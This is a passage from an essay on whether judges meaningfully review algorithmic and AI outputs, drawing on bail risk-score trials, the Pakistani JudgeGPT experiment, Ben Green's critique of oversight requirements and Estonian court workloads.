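Some procedures require reviewers to give a reason for departing from the software's answer but not for following it, so reviewers have extra work only when they disagree. Chinese courts reportedly had such a rule before December 2022.

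Finally, people who rely on software may lose practice. The clearest evidence comes from a study of Polish doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). When they worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. Nobody seems to have measured the same effect in judges.

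### What judges do with risk scores

Most of the field evidence comes from American bail hearings, where software predicts whether an arrested person will miss a court date or be arrested again. A risk score is much less than a judgment, because it contains no reasons or findings of fact about the alleged crime, and the judge still makes the whole decision. But researchers can check some of the predictions against what released people did.

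Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, reported the first randomised trial, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and the judge received a printout from the Public Safety Assessment only in even-numbered cases. The assessment calculates three risk scores from a person's age and criminal record and recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.

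The printout made almost no difference to the overall results. Of the 943 people whose judge had no printout, 705 avoided cash bail, as did 705 of the 948 whose judge had one.

However, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the printout did change some individual decisions. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it. The judge became stricter with some people and more lenient with others, so the changes cancelled out. They didn't make the decisions measurably more accurate, and the judge was not reliably right when overruling the recommendation. Following the recommendation every time would have been worse still, because it would have imposed cash bail on too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

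These are interim results from one county. The same judge handled both groups of cases, so the judge may have learned something from the printouts and applied it to the odd-numbered cases. That would make the effect look smaller than it was.

In a later trial in Utah, judges decided from paper files, without hearing anyone. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they couldn't see the score, and in 46.1% when they could. Judges who saw a recommendation of release still rejected it about 72% of the time. Counting both kinds of recommendation, agreement rose by about six percentage points when judges saw the score, nearly the same as in Wisconsin, even though the Utah judges had only a paper file to go on.

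A recommendation can also influence judges without giving them new information, as it did in Kentucky. Judges there set bail by telephone in a few minutes, after a court officer tells them whether the defendant's risk is low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a state law added a recommendation not to require money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, while the scores stayed the same. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

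Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist who published the first study of this law in 2018, found that judges often ignored the recommendation. Bail practice changed at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits, and the number of people released rose only a little. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases to isolate the recommendation's effect, comparing defendants who received one with high-risk defendants, who did not. The recommendation raised the share of defendants who did not have to pay by 10 to 15 percentage points. About 90% of cases qualified for leniency, but judges demanded money in roughly half of those.

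Albright explains the shift by blame. In a simplified version of the model, a judge demands money if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *D*,

where *p* is the chance that a released defendant causes trouble, *B* the blame the judge would then receive, *q* the chance that demanding money keeps the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. With *p* = 0.2, *B* = 10, *q* = 0.5 and *D* = 3, the left side is 2 and the right side 1.5, so the judge demands money. Once the legislature has recommended release, the judge can point to the law if something goes wrong. If that lowers *B* to 6, the left side falls to 1.2 and the defendant goes home, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

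The explanation is plausible, but the duty to give a reason began at the same time as the recommendations, so the figures can't separate the effect of protection from blame and the effect of the minor inconvenience of explaining a decision. Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often.

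In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether judges are right to overrule an algorithm's score. They used data from a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States, where judges receive cases more or less at random. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look worse merely for releasing more people. Overruling the algorithm increased the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overruling it at random.

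The remaining tenth of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, but made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an address in another state. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant, released before trial, was arrested for a serious violent crime.

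In Wisconsin, the judge was more accurate than the recommendation alone, but in the other city most judges were less accurate than the algorithm. The tools and methods differed, so we can't conclude much about reviewers in general from either result. The evidence from bail hearings gives more reason to worry about judges wrongly overruling the algorithm than about judges following it blindly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the research that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and they cite a Virginia study in which the scores' influence declined over time.

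That is reassuring about risk scores but less so about draft judgments, because accepting a finished draft may save a judge hours of work, while following a risk score saves hardly any.

### Judges working with language models

The largest experiment so far is *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), which randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts to three groups. One group got JudgeGPT, an assistant built for Pakistani trial courts, and training in how to use it. Another got access to AI and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. The courts need the help because Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 residents and had 2.26 million cases pending at the end of 2024, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

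Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that judges sent JudgeGPT an average of 212 requests after the specific training, compared with 25 after the general training. To measure quality, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5-mini, compare pairs of judgments written by the same judge before and after the training. GPT-5-mini rated the later judgment better 59% of the time. Two experienced lawyers checked 90 pairs and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 70.6% of them, and with each other on 73%.

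The lawyers' agreement makes the measurement more credible, though it also shows how far experts differ on what a good judgment is. A language model may also rate text higher if a language model helped to write it. The comparison doesn't show what happens when JudgeGPT is wrong. To find out, the researchers would have to identify the mistakes in its answers and count how many the judges let through.

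Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students AI summaries of legal complaints or complaints with passages highlighted by AI, to test how efficiently they worked. None of the students reviewed a draft judgment. There seems to be no published experiment that tested whether judges caught known errors in drafts they were given.

PYMNTS reports on two American cases from 2025 in which federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that turned out to contain errors. The judges said the drafts had skipped their usual checks. Both orders went out under the judges' names, and lawyers in the disputes noticed the errors afterward. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

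Some judges guard against this by deciding first. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas for over 20 years, sometimes reaches his decision and then has AI draft the ruling, in a field he knows well. He also co-wrote Jaitley, Linna and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), a survey that 112 of 502 federal judges answered. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026), more than 60% of those 112 judges had used AI in their work at least once, but only 22.4% used it weekly or daily. The judges used AI mostly for legal research.

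### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Many laws address worries about software by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that this is a mistake because people mostly can't provide the required oversight. It also argues that the requirement makes people feel safer about adopting a flawed system and shifts blame from vendors and the officials who chose the system to the person overseeing it.

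Latvia's payment orders illustrate the second point. If Parliament again required a judge to sign every order, the orders would look safer. But debtors like Ozola would be no better off, because the judge would have no more information than the program has.

Green's first point is broadly consistent with the bail studies, though he wrote before most of them were complete, and they test only one kind of software. A defender of oversight can reply that a signature alone isn't review. EU data protection authorities took this view in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, under which human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The skilled tenth of judges in the mid-Atlantic city suggests that real review is possible.

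But anyone who replies this way concedes much of what Green wants. He proposes that before an agency adopts the software, it should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine that evidence. Neither the 2018 guidelines nor China's 2022 opinions require such evidence. His argument also doesn't justify removing the judge and keeping the software, because if nobody can supervise a system properly, a court may have to do without the system.

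### Signing a draft and hearing an appeal

The human reviewer may be a judge who signs a draft or one who hears an appeal afresh, and the two work under very different conditions.

| | Signing a draft | Hearing an appeal afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The file and the software's account of it | The file, the first decision and the loser's objections, with power to question people |
| Workload | Every case | Only cases that somebody appeals |
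| Incentives | Agreeing takes minutes, disagreeing means rewriting | The judge must decide and give reasons either way |
| Accountability | Responsible for the text, but nobody can see how closely the judge read it | The reasons have to answer the loser's arguments |

The most useful difference between an appeal and a judge's review of the draft is that, on appeal, someone wants to find the mistake. If the draft left out Wang's handwritten receipt, the judge signing the draft would have to notice the omission among dozens of pages. On appeal, Wang's lawyer would put the receipt on the first page of the appeal.

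The appeal judge can still be pulled toward the first decision, because the judge sees it even in a fresh review. The review is also less independent than it looks if the higher court uses the same language model, because whatever led the software to overlook the receipt the first time could lead it to do so again when it summarizes the appeal.

Signing has the one advantage of covering people who would never appeal. A judge who read every file properly would protect them better than any appeal could, but the workload makes this unlikely in the courts that want the software.

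### Whether Estonian judges have the time

Estonian judges appear to have had little spare time in 2025. Civil filings rose 6.5% over 2024 and criminal cases rose 6.3%, according to ERR News's summary of the chief justice's annual report. If the same judges work the same hours, 6.5% more cases means about 6% less time for each. The courts also finished fewer cases than they received, so backlogs grew. Public trust in the courts fell to 62%, the lowest in seven years.

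By a rough calculation, if judges gave each petition for an order for payment a real review of 15 minutes, the work would take about 11,400 hours a year at the 2020 volume. That is the full-time work of nearly six of the 164 county court judges. Spending an hour on each of the 25,000 to 30,000 consumer loan claims would take another 12 to 15 judges. So few candidates pass the judicial exam that Estonia could not quickly fill that many posts.

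The number of judges is only part of it, however. Estonia has one judge for every 5,200 residents and Ireland one for every 28,000. Yet after visiting Ireland, Kõve, Estonia's chief justice, admitted that its run-down courthouses can often handle cases far more efficiently than Estonia's modern, digital system. The comparison is loose because the two countries divide work differently among judges, lawyers and other officials.

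Heavier demand does not always make a court slower. Estonia's administrative courts had 35.9% more cases in 2025 than in 2019, but they cut their average time from 154 days in 2024 to 142 in 2025. The civil courts, which would have to check payment orders and drafts, are in a worse position. A civil judge who is short of time could much more easily skip reading the evidence behind a fluent draft than skip the hearing or the judgment, because people would notice if either of those was missing.

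### Conditions for meaningful review

The ways in which review fails suggest six conditions that it should meet. Researchers have tested only some of them, and mostly outside courts.

1. The reviewer has relevant information that the software did not use. The best bail judges did better than the algorithm for this reason, but many of their colleagues had similar information and used it badly. Access is therefore necessary without being enough.
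2. The reviewer reaches a provisional view before seeing the software's answer. The anchoring experiments support this, and Rodriguez and the Shenzhen judges described earlier work in roughly this order. None of the court trials compared the two orders.
3. The reviewer has enough time. This sounds too obvious to need testing, but no trial described here varied the time judges had, so nobody knows how much is enough.
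4. Agreeing takes as much effort as disagreeing. Kentucky suggests that small changes in incentives affect decisions. A court could require a sentence of reasons in both cases, or in neither.
5. The reviewer finds out which corrections were right. In laboratory studies of crime prediction, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, people who learned at once whether they had been right did much better than people who didn't. Courts can provide such feedback on bail, but rarely in a dispute like Tamm's.
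6. The reviewer regularly decides some cases without the software. The colonoscopy study is a reason to want this, but it is the only evidence here and it is indirect.

A court could test its own review directly by planting drafts with known errors, such as ignoring a receipt on page 30, among the real ones. It would stop the planted drafts before they reached the parties. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. If judges caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the court could estimate *d* at 60%, give or take 10 percentage points. To estimate *f*, it would have to include drafts that experienced judges had already found correct and count how many the reviewers changed for the worse.
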